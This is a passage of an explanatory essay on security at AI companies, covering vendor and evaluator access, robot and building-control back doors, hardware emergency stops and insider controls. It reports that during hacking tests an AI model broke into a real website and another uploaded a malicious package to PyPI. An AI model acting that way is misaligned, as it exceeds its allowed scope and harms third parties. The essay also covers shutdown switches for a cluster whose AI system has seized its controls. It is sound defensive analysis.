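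Contractors don't need hidden code to get in, because the company gives them a login. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 companies, because it considered the model dangerously good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Within weeks the press reported that a group of outsiders was also using it.

Anthropic said on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The company said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. Techopedia noted that Anthropic had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data.

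Almost everything else comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. In that account, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and used it regularly afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays from the same report that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's network location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned from data that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup.

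The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials and did harmless tasks with the model, such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. These articles repeat one another, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

If the press account is right, two suppliers contributed to the incident. Mercor's stolen data helped the group work out the model's address, and the contractor's login let them reach a place from which they could use it. The technology news site TNW argued that the group had exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's more than it had bypassed Anthropic's security. That seems fair, but it omits that guessing the address should have achieved nothing if the model accepted only accounts with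 permission to use it.

The public record does not show whether the contractor's account had that permission or whether nothing behind the address checked permissions. If the account had it, either the account had more access than the work required or the contractor misused access that was necessary. If nothing checked permissions, that would be an accidental flaw. Neither case would be a back door, since there is no sign that anyone built the route as a hidden way in. Anthropic could have solved the first problem by narrowing the account's access, but the second only by adding a check at the model itself.

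David Lindner, security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, but gave no evidence. His argument about numbers is much stronger, because every additional partner brings staff whom Anthropic did not hire and computers it does not manage.

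*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the incident a breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than Anthropic's statement. The essay also lists two lapses from March 2026 that did not involve suppliers or contractors. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

A company and its partner can also create a risk that neither intended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes hacking tests in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test environments connected to the internet. In one test, Anthropic asked its Opus 4.7 model to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When the model could not reach the fictional target, it found the real site and broke into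 it. In another, the Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. While the package was there, Anthropic unwittingly exposed others to the kind of danger that AI companies face from their own suppliers.

### Evaluators whose access never ends

AI companies also give outside evaluators access to their models. Apollo Research, for example, tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, and METR measures how well models carry out long tasks. Evaluators often need to test a model before release, and sometimes without its safety restrictions, so their accounts can be more valuable to a thief than an ordinary customer's.

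Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examined this access in a May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff from AI companies. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, and leaves out access by government regulators.

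Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks, including theft of the model, tampering with it and stolen credentials. The most relevant to back doors is what they call access persistence, in which an evaluator's access still works after the agreed period and somebody exploits it. This could easily happen if the evaluator delivers its findings, everyone moves on to the next model, and nobody has a reason to think about the old account. Like a departed engineer's key, such an account is not strictly a back door.

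They rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The table gives their ratings for access persistence.

| What the evaluator can do | Risk if the access outlives its term |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Medium |
| See or use system settings, such as the system prompt | Medium |
| Read the weights and other internals | Not rated |
| Change the weights or the safety controls | High |
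| Use tools and outside systems connected to the model | High |
| Reach the computers that run the model | High |

The high ratings make sense, because someone who can still change a model months later could plant a model backdoor after all the tests are over, and Hurel and colleagues consider access to the underlying computers the hardest to detect and revoke. Continued read access to the weights has no rating, but it probably belongs with the high risks. Someone with an old account could copy a newer version of the model, or copy it slowly while nobody was watching.

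Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and the evidence for this risk is thin. They document no case in which someone exploited an evaluator's old account. Their one example is a contractor that left open an online folder listing websites for use in training Anthropic's models. The cause was a configuration error rather than an evaluator's forgotten login, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused the contents. Still, they note that lingering access is a familiar problem throughout computer security, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to be free of it.

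### Which defences would have helped

The cheapest defence is an inventory of every library and program in use, with its version and supplier. Thapa and colleagues extend the idea to AI with inventories that make a system's dependencies visible. On the day Freund published his findings, a company with a good inventory could have checked it for the two affected versions of XZ Utils within minutes, while a company without one had to inspect its machines. But an inventory only helps once somebody knows what to look for, and before 29 March it would have listed XZ Utils as an ordinary component. It also needs to include the software in management controllers, which is easy to overlook because it is not part of the operating system.

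A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so several people can build the program independently and compare the results. The comparison would reveal whether an intruder had altered the program while the supplier's machines were building it, as one did at the software company SolarWinds in 2020. It would not by itself have exposed the XZ back door, because everyone who built the library from Jia Tan's package in the same way would have got the same harmful file. Comparing the package with the public repository would have revealed the extra script. A facility usually cannot rebuild closed products, including much of the software in management controllers, because it does not have the source code.

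Signing updates stops anyone on the network between the supplier and the facility from replacing them. Like signed training data, signed updates offer no protection when the signer is compromised or malicious. SolarWinds signed an update that attackers had altered, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Jia Tan, the maintainer who put a back door in XZ, signed the releases that contained it.

A company could delay installing updates in the hope that someone else finds any back door first. A delay of five weeks would have been just enough in the XZ case, but it would also leave a facility exposed to flaws such as the one in MegaRAC for five weeks after a fix was available. It seems best to install urgent security fixes quickly and delay other updates, although an attacker could disguise a back door as an urgent fix.

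The main defence for people's access is to make it expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers set credentials to expire, and that developers and evaluators together check who still has access, look for dormant accounts and follow a checklist when an evaluation ends. The same rules could cover a server maker's technicians or the remote services that robot makers keep for maintenance. Automatic expiry is better than a checklist alone because it closes accounts that everyone has forgotten, and failing to renew access that is still needed only causes inconvenience.

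Expiring access would not have prevented the Mythos Preview incident, because the contractor was still working for Anthropic and the group reportedly got in on the first day. Narrower permissions and a check at the model would have helped more in that case. The thieves in the Drift case took refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new passes when the old ones run out, so short-lived passes are of little use unless the company also cancels the refresh tokens. Closing an account does not remove any second account that its holder created while inside.

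### Security without less scrutiny

Restricting outsiders can shut out independent evaluators, who are among the few people able to check an AI company's claims about its models. The company has commercial reasons to think well of those models, and if it dislikes the evaluators' findings, it could use security as an excuse to keep them out. Hurel and colleagues take the drawbacks of restriction seriously, citing a UK government paper from September 2025 which found that evaluators already struggle to get the information they need, and researchers who warn that very strict rules could concentrate power and stifle important research.

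Limited access can also make an evaluation much weaker. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who could only talk to the models, mostly missed the planted loyalty. An evaluator who is only allowed to send prompts to a leading company's model could miss a planted behaviour too. Ideally, the evaluator would also be able to examine the model's internal activity and training data, which are what a company least wants to share.

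Hurel and colleagues propose making deep access safer rather than imposing a general restriction. They use three levels of access, taken from other researchers. At the lowest level, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, they also get partial access to the internals and may be able to train the model further on their own data. At the highest level, they can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company and the evaluator would choose the level each test requires, and everyone would use the same names for the levels to avoid misunderstandings.

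For the most sensitive tests, evaluators would study the model inside a secure enclave, without receiving a copy of the weights. This would have prevented the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, whose complete weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after Meta distributed the model to approved researchers. Evaluators would also undergo a security assessment before getting access, and the company would log and review their sessions. In return, contracts would protect evaluators who do research in good faith.

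An enclave protects quite well against theft, but it also gives the developer new influence over the test. If the developer alone decides which tools may run inside and which results may leave, it could block an awkward experiment on security grounds. It could also learn from the session logs what an evaluator is looking for, perhaps early enough to correct that behaviour before the final test without dealing with its cause. A neutral organisation could run the enclave or hold the logs, but the developer would then have to trust the staff and software of another supplier.

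The EU's Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to give evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but there is no agreed definition of "sufficient". Hurel and colleagues do not offer one, though they hope developers and evaluators will settle on common terms. They also want both groups to collect data on which risks occur and which controls work. Until that data exists, a company that refuses access on security grounds should at least be able to name the risk it fears and explain why an enclave and an expiring account would not be enough.

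## What could a back door into robots or building systems do?

A supplier's forgotten connection to a robot or a cooling plant can let an intruder move machinery as well as see data. The intruder could make a robot hit somebody, run a generator outside its limits until it breaks, or disable the controls that staff would use to stop either machine. A company can restore altered model weights from a saved copy, but it has to replace a broken generator, and an injured person may not recover.

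Institutional control includes the ability to stop a system. For a model running on a cluster, the last resort is to cut the electricity, and someone with hidden access to the power controls could prevent staff from doing so.

### The hidden tunnel in Unitree's robot dog

The clearest documented back door in a robot was in the Go1, a four-legged machine from the Chinese company Unitree. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that the robot connected to CloudSail, a commercial service for controlling equipment remotely, every time it started. AHA!, a hackers' group that helped them publish the finding, reported in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that Unitree did not document the connection or let owners choose whether to have it. Anyone with a valid key to the service could take complete control of the robot and use it to reach other computers on the same network.

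CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* notes that all three versions had the tunnel, including an $8,500 model aimed at research institutions. Watching through the robots' cameras was even easier than controlling the robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a public web interface could see where the robots were and, without logging in, view live video from those that were online. Strangers might have been able to see the benches and whiteboards in a laboratory that owned one.

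The researchers first told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023. They published their findings on 21 March 2025, and two days later Unitree cancelled the key without announcing it. AHA! still advised owners to disable the service, because the company could issue a new key at any time.

Unitree later blamed hackers who had illegally obtained its management keys, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The company also said that it had stopped making the Go1 two years earlier and that later models did not use the service. Stolen keys would explain how outsiders got in, but not why owners had never heard of the tunnel. AHA! classed the tunnel as "hidden functionality", and it was a back door even if Unitree only wanted an easy way to repair its robots.

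### Flaws that can spread from robot to robot

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a weakness in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range without further human help.

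The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and by their account it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a database kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes UniPwn as command injection, a flaw that made the robots run text as a command when they should have treated it only as data. All the affected robots also shared the same built-in encryption keys, which made the flaw much easier to exploit. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had either introduced such weaknesses on purpose or been sloppy, and that "both answers are equally bad". For someone choosing a supplier, sloppiness may be less bad, since a careless company can improve its testing. Nobody has published evidence that Unitree planted the UniPwn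 flaw.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two flaws that let an attacker run programs on Unitree's Go2 robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded a weakness in how Unitree protects its software updates, apparently in every model then on sale. An attacker could alter an update and a robot would still accept it as genuine, although nobody had publicly shown a way to deliver such an update.

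In August Laflamme disclosed two more weaknesses, this time in the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take over the robot completely, then spy through its cameras and microphones, replace the AI models that interpret what it sees, or switch off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so a collision could seriously hurt someone. Laflamme showed the attack spreading from one robot to another, but only with two machines in one room. Nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse with dozens.

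Unitree handled this report much better. It closed the part of the route that ran through its cloud service and paid Laflamme $5,000. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any software release had fixed the remaining problems in the robots.

The long list of Unitree findings does not show that other makers' robots are safer. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites an advisory about several vulnerabilities in the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. Makris also found a back door in garden robots from Yarbo, a company headquartered in New York. Sims reports in *Your Yarbo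 lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* that every unit came with hidden access for the maker's engineers, and that if an owner removed it, the next software update restored it. Through Yarbo's systems, Makris could see information from around 11,000 devices.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

Alias Robotics examined the G1 in 2025 and found that it reported to outside servers every 300 seconds. In the abstract of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) writes that the robot was sending audio and visual data without the owner's explicit consent. But the messages he captured show only the battery's state, the joints' positions and temperatures, the robot's orientation and a list of running programs.

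His figures for the amount of data also conflict. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 2.5 kilobits a second. He gives the rate as 1.03 megabits a second, which is roughly 400 times higher and would have produced about 77 million bytes. The lower rate is far too slow for useful video. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that the robot sent audio or video out. It was equipped to send both, since its microphones fed an internal data stream continuously and it had software for streaming video to the cloud.

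According to Pandaily, Unitree says its robots work offline by default, connect only with the user's permission, and send basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. Mayoral-Vilches placed the servers in China's network infrastructure and found no consent screen or way to opt out. A longer recording by an independent laboratory could resolve much of this disagreement. Alias Robotics also develops an AI security tool of the kind that he describes in his report as the only viable defence, which is a reason to trust the report's measurements more than its conclusions.

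The reporting alone was not a back door because it only sent data out, but a program on the robot also received updates and commands from Unitree. The company advertises remote updates, so this is ordinary supplier access, but the laboratory that owns the robot still has to control it.

| Finding | Robots | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudSail tunnel, March 2025 | Go1 | Back door | Somebody installed it as a way in, and owners were not told |
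| UniPwn, September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Flaw | The robots ran text that they should have treated as data |
| Reports to outside servers, September 2025 | G1 | Undisclosed data collection, according to Alias Robotics | Data went out, but the reports gave nobody access |
| Laflamme's findings, February and August 2026 | Go2, G1 | Flaws | Programming and design mistakes, with no evidence of intent |
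| Yarbo's remote access | All Yarbo units | Back door | The maker installed it and updates restored it |

### Cooling, power and doors

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Pumps send chilled water to air-cooling units or, in many AI clusters, liquid to metal plates on the chips. Small computers called controllers read the temperatures and adjust the pumps, valves and fans. Other controllers manage the power supply, including the batteries that take over if the grid fails and the diesel generators that start a little later. A door controller checks each badge against a list and releases the lock if the badge is on it.

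Suppliers often keep remote access to this equipment because few people know how to repair it and a stopped chiller is too urgent to wait for one of them to travel. A technician monitoring the readings remotely may also notice a failing pump before it breaks. The machines can outlast several generations of software, and Thapa and colleagues list old systems, continuous operation and short testing windows among the constraints on infrastructure operators. A data centre, for example, cannot easily turn off its cooling for an afternoon to install an update. An approved connection is ordinary contractor access, but a modem a contractor installed during construction and left off the handover documents would be a back door.

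Outsiders have reached an AI company's building controls at least once. In 2013 two researchers, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, got into the system that managed heating and cooling at Google's office in Sydney. They damaged nothing and reported it to Google. In 2023 the security company Trellix found nine flaws in two products that data centres use to manage power. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker switch off servers, but Trellix knew of nobody who had used them that way.

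Commands can also destroy power equipment. In a 2007 test, the US government's Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending harmful commands to its circuit breaker. Data centres rely on similar generators, but correctly set modern protective relays should block such commands.

Someone with a back door into a door controller could let an intruder in and record the entry under another person's name, or lock authorized staff out. A lockout happened by accident at Facebook in October 2021, when a faulty network change took its services offline and employees reported that their badges no longer opened doors. An intruder who attacked the cooling and the doors together could delay the engineers who came to fix the cooling.

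### How quickly a room heats up

Suppose that one megawatt of servers stands in a room containing 1,000 cubic metres of air, and the cooling stops completely. The servers release one million joules of heat every second. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and it takes about 1,005 joules to warm one kilogram of air by 1°C. If all the heat stays in the air, the temperature rises each second by

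1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.2 × 1,005) ≈ 0.8°C

At that rate, a room at 25°C would reach 45°C in about 24 seconds.

Real rooms warm more slowly because the servers, racks, floor and walls absorb much of the heat. Warming 20 tonnes of metal by 1°C takes about 10 million joules, at about 500 joules per kilogram. If the room contained that much metal and it warmed evenly with the air, each degree would take about 11.2 million joules instead of 1.2 million. The temperature would then rise by about 0.09°C a second and take almost four minutes to reach 45°C. Metal does not warm that evenly, so the air would probably heat up faster than this, but more slowly than in the calculation for air alone. Cold water left in the pipes can also slow the warming for a while if the pumps and fans still run.

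Chips also protect themselves by slowing down and then switching off when they get too hot, so a cooling attack would most likely interrupt a training run rather than destroy servers. To cause permanent damage, an attacker would probably also have to interfere with the servers' own protection, perhaps through their management controllers. Liquid-cooled chips overheat sooner than air-cooled ones when the flow stops, because very little liquid sits next to each chip.

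### Triton and the safety system

The best precedent for an attack on the means of stopping a machine is a 2017 intrusion at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's last automatic defence was a safety system, made by Schneider Electric, that was separate from the computers running normal production and shut the process down if it detected dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure. Intruders moved through the company's network to an engineer's workstation and used it to install a hidden back door, later called Triton, in the safety controllers. This software let them read and change the controllers' memory.

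The intruders were discovered because they made a mistake that caused one of the controllers' internal checks to fail, and the system shut the plant down as designed. Nobody was hurt. If their software had worked, the plant could have kept running normally while they waited, but it would have had no reliable protection if the pressure later rose. In 2022 the US government published charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute. He has not stood trial.

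Triton shows that a determined attacker can reach a safety system through ordinary office computers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked the changes, but somebody had left it set to allow reprogramming. A data centre or robot laboratory could make the same mistake with a safety controller that suppliers update over the network.

An attack on a data centre or robot laboratory would probably do less harm than one on a petrochemical plant. The plant contains large amounts of flammable or toxic material under pressure, so a failed safety system could kill many people. A data centre mostly contains hot electronics. It also has batteries that can burn, stored fuel, high-voltage equipment and sometimes a fire-suppression gas that displaces oxygen, but an attack on its controls would more often cause financial loss than deaths. A robot laboratory falls somewhere between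 the two, since one machine can badly injure the person beside it but is unlikely to hurt a whole neighbourhood. Triton also required specialised knowledge of one industrial product, whereas Laflamme spent about three months investigating the G1, a robot that costs around $20,000.

### The record at AI facilities

No one is publicly known to have used hidden access to injure a person or damage equipment at an AI facility. Researchers carried out the robot takeovers as demonstrations, and Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey of 89 studies that found no major documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot.

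On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced mobile robots and connected power inverters to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that listed equipment cannot receive new authorisation, and that the reasons for the listing included potential hacking and supply chain risks. Some of the inverters connect data centres to the grid, according to Circuit Digest's *US Slams the Door on Chinese Humanoid Robots Over National Security* (2026). The rule depends on where a company makes a device, whether or not anyone has found a back door in it, and it does not secure the robots that laboratories already own.

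The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has occurred. A pump that an attacker has shut off looks much like one that has broken, and many industrial controllers keep few records. AI companies also rent much of their computing, so they may never see the logs of the buildings that house it. Independent tests of cooling, power and door controls would be the most useful evidence, but no leading AI company has published one of its own controls.

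### Keeping outside commands away

The basic defence is to put robots and building controls on separate networks, with no direct route to office computers or the training cluster. An intruder who takes over a robot then cannot use it to reach the weights. Mayoral-Vilches recommends putting Unitree robots on isolated Wi-Fi and turning off their Bluetooth. Bluetooth bypasses the network's boundaries, so UniPwn could spread between two robots that shared no network.

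A supplier's connection should stay closed until it is needed. When a technician has to adjust a chiller, a member of staff can open a session to that one machine, watch and record the work, and close the session afterwards. This would stop anyone from using a forgotten account to get in when no session is open. But the person watching may not know enough about chillers to recognise a harmful command, and watching a technician install a software update doesn't reveal what the update contains.

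If a supplier only needs to monitor equipment, the operator can use a one-way data link, often called a data diode. This is an optical fibre with only a light source at the building's end and only a detector at the other, so temperature readings can leave the building but commands cannot come back along the same fibre. The supplier can still see that a pump is failing, but somebody on site has to fix it. A diode is a poor choice for a robot with cameras, because it does not stop recordings from leaving.

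### Emergency stops that need no software

Software that prevents collisions is useful but should not be the last protection. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) successfully attacked all seven types of safety filter they tested, in simulation and on a real G1 robot. These filters are programs that change a robot's planned movement if it would hit something. An attacker with no back door or special access could defeat them with an ordinary request that sent the robot elsewhere before it finished its original task. Each request was harmless alone, but the detour left the robot in a position from which the filter could no longer prevent a collision. The filters depend on settings that suit a particular task and room, and nobody has a general method for choosing them.

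A hard-wired emergency stop does not depend on such settings. Pressing the button breaks the circuit that powers the motors, and software cannot override it. The motors should stay off until someone resets the button by hand. Software could evidently override Yarbo's emergency shutdown, because Makris could restart a mower remotely while its owner was activating the shutdown.

Cutting the power can also cause an accident, because a humanoid robot usually falls over when it loses power. Designers can give the robot a second or two to lower itself first, provided that a simple hardware timer then cuts the power whether or not it has done so. People still have to keep clear of the robot.

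A data centre needs a different arrangement, because an attacker might want to stop the cooling. Independent temperature switches can turn off the servers if the room gets too hot, even when the main control system reports normal readings. The organisation should also have a manual switch that cuts power to a training cluster, in case an intruder or the AI system running there has taken over the usual controls. This switch has to disconnect the backup batteries and generators as well as the grid supply, or they will keep the servers running.

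A saboteur could also use such a switch, and people have shut down data centres by pressing one accidentally. A cover, a camera and restricted access to the room reduce that risk. Requiring two approvals would reduce it further, but could dangerously delay a shutdown in an emergency. Even a perfect switch stops only the machines connected to it, so a copy of the model at another site would keep running.

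## What limits the access of one employee or one AI agent?

Most sensitive actions in an AI facility, such as copying weights, changing a system prompt or opening a supplier's connection, are less urgent than an emergency shutdown and can usually wait until someone else has reviewed the request. A facility can therefore arrange its work so that no employee or AI agent can take these actions alone and unnoticed.

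Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. An insider's means now include the company's own models, which can help them search documents or write code. Most staff controls reduce opportunity, while vetting deals mainly with motive, which is much harder to observe.

### Narrow access that runs out

Least privilege tends to weaken as people change jobs. An engineer who moves from the data team to the training team needs new permissions on her first day, but removing the old ones is less urgent. After three moves she may have more access than anyone intended. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can use an internal model, train it further or reach its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also ask for the number of people who can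 use versions with fewer safety filters. A company that cannot produce these figures is probably not applying least privilege.

Some people need broad access, including storage administrators and, increasingly, outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the test, they can get source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their work is a valuable check on the company, but this access also makes their staff insiders.

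Setting permissions to expire automatically removes some of the access people no longer need. If an engineer needs a dataset for two weeks but her permission lasts a year, anyone who steals her login has 26 times as long to use it. Expiry fails when renewal takes one click and everyone clicks out of habit. It also does little to stop someone who acts quickly. A fast connection can transfer a trillion-parameter model in about 13 minutes, so even a one-hour permission is long enough for a theft unless limits on outgoing data prevent it.

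When someone leaves, the company should close all of that person's access at once, ideally through a single staff directory that every system checks. This misses any access outside the directory, such as a shared password or a program that still runs under the leaver's name. It also comes too late for files already taken. Linwei Ding downloaded Google's documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Reviewing a leaver's recent downloads may be as useful as closing the account.

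### A second person's approval

Multi-party authorisation can be extremely effective if the approver pays attention. Suppose that 1% of requesters are malicious, that everyone makes the same number of requests, and that an independent approver wrongly consents to 1% of the malicious ones. The share of all requests that are both harmful and approved is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that the approver gives 90% of approvals without reading the request. A malicious request then succeeds whenever nobody reads it, and 1% of the time when somebody does:

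0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

Harmful approvals have risen about ninetyfold, although the company's rules and software have not changed. Adding a second approver with the same habits barely helps, even if the two are inattentive at different times.

| Approval arrangement | Harmful requests approved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One approver who reads everything | 1 |
| One approver who leaves 90% unread | 90 |
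| Two approvers who each leave 90% unread | 81 |

The calculation also holds only if the approver is independent. An insider who can choose the approver will pick a friend or someone too rushed to check carefully. The software can prevent this by assigning approvers at random from the people who understand the work. Approval gives no protection if the two conspire, but an insider who has to recruit a colleague is much more likely to be exposed.

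A company can measure how often people approve requests without reading them by occasionally sending one that nobody should approve. The most useful remedy is probably to ask for fewer approvals, since a person can read three requests a day but probably won't read eighty.

### Separate duties, vetting and logs

Multi-party authorisation requires two people to approve the same action. Separation of duties splits a process so that each person can do only part of it. For example, the engineer who writes a change to the training code cannot install it, and the person who runs the storage system has no control over its logs.

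Without separation of duties, one employee can withhold access to an entire network. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, did this in 2008, when he controlled the administrator passwords for the city's main network and refused for more than a week to hand them over. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists him among well-known insiders. Separation of duties often fails in small teams, where one person covers for a sick colleague and keeps both roles. It also fails if an administrator can grant himself the role he lacks.

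Vetting means checking a person's identity, work history and criminal record before granting access to sensitive work. It can reveal past trouble, but a well-prepared foreign agent has an ordinary past, and some people turn against their employer only after joining. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed US government checks and still spied for well over a decade.

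The US government now vets cleared staff continuously, but a private company cannot see many of the records these checks use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists personnel vetting for sensitive AI work among the tasks that need cooperation between companies and governments. Delaney and colleagues doubt that even world-class vetting can eliminate the risk from insiders.

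Logs are useful against administrators only if administrators cannot edit them. Each machine should send its entries immediately to a separate system, run by different people, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. Each entry can also carry a hash that depends on everything before it. If *e*<sub>*n*</sub> is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, the system stores

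*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Altering entry 500 changes *h*<sub>500</sub> and every hash after it. If the company copies the latest hash every hour to a place the administrator cannot access, the next comparison with that copy will reveal the change. An administrator can still turn logging off before acting, so an alarm should go off if log entries suddenly stop. A complete log can still show the wrong person's name if the insider used somebody else's login.

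### What a staff monitor finds

Nobody can read all these logs, so companies use software to look for unusual behaviour, and staff follow up on what it finds. OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The job involved "correlating data from various sources" and conducting discreet investigations with the legal and personnel departments.

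Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.9 × 5 = 4.5 correct alerts

0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50 false alerts

The company gets about 54 alerts, of which 4 or 5 are right. About eleven in twelve flagged employees are therefore innocent, even though the monitor seems very accurate. An alert can justify a closer look, but it is a poor basis for an accusation.

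Reducing false flags from 1% to 0.1% would improve these odds far more than catching more spies would. Nearly half of the alerts would then be correct. At the 1% rate, even a monitor that found all five spies would be wrong in about 50 of 55 alerts.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that a low number of flagged staff is evidence of safety, provided that vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. When almost all flags are errors, their number mostly reflects how often the monitor is wrong. A company could lower the number of flags by making the monitor less sensitive.

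### Objections to controlling staff

The usual complaint is that security slows research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. If 200 requests a day each cause a ten-minute wait, staff spend 33 hours a day waiting. Requiring approval for only the 20 most dangerous actions a day cuts this to just over three hours, and approvers are more likely to read what they approve. Weak controls can also cause delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training and moved researchers to security work.

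Secrecy may harm research as well as delay it. AI research grew out of universities, and NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture because it attracts staff and encourages new ideas. But OpenAI had already made exceptions while developing its o1 model, when it let only certain vetted employees discuss the project, and only in some parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. Such rules reduce the number of people who can steal an idea, but also the number who might notice a mistake in it. A reasonable compromise is to restrict technical details while letting reports of safety problems circulate widely.

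Controls can also turn into suspicion of employees because of their nationality. The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer accused of secretly recording meetings at OpenAI, could easily encourage this. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from countries that worry the security team, and that four of the five malicious employees are among them. If the team watches only those 1,000 people, it monitors 996 innocent people and misses the fifth malicious employee.

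Nationality can matter, because governments sometimes pressure citizens abroad through their families. But a company can respond by helping the employee. Delaney and colleagues ask whether companies have confidential channels for staff who believe that someone is targeting them. Employees will probably use such a channel only if reporting a threat does not endanger their own job or access. Everyone with the same access should face the same checks.

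The hardest objection concerns whistleblowers, because an employee who collects evidence of wrongdoing can look much like a spy. Both may open documents they do not usually read and contact outsiders. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its model tests properly. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible, and the employees said no extra security followed.

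Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, 2026) add that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They find this telling, though the order of events does not prove that the warnings caused the dismissals. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may still make other employees less willing to speak up.

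A protected reporting channel should lead to someone outside the employee's chain of command, such as a board committee, and the security team should not be able to read the reports. Investigators should also need a second approval, perhaps from a lawyer, before they examine a named employee's messages. The recipient of a report also needs the power to stop a test, because the two OpenAI employees reached the right people and were still ignored.

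### What changes when the insider is software

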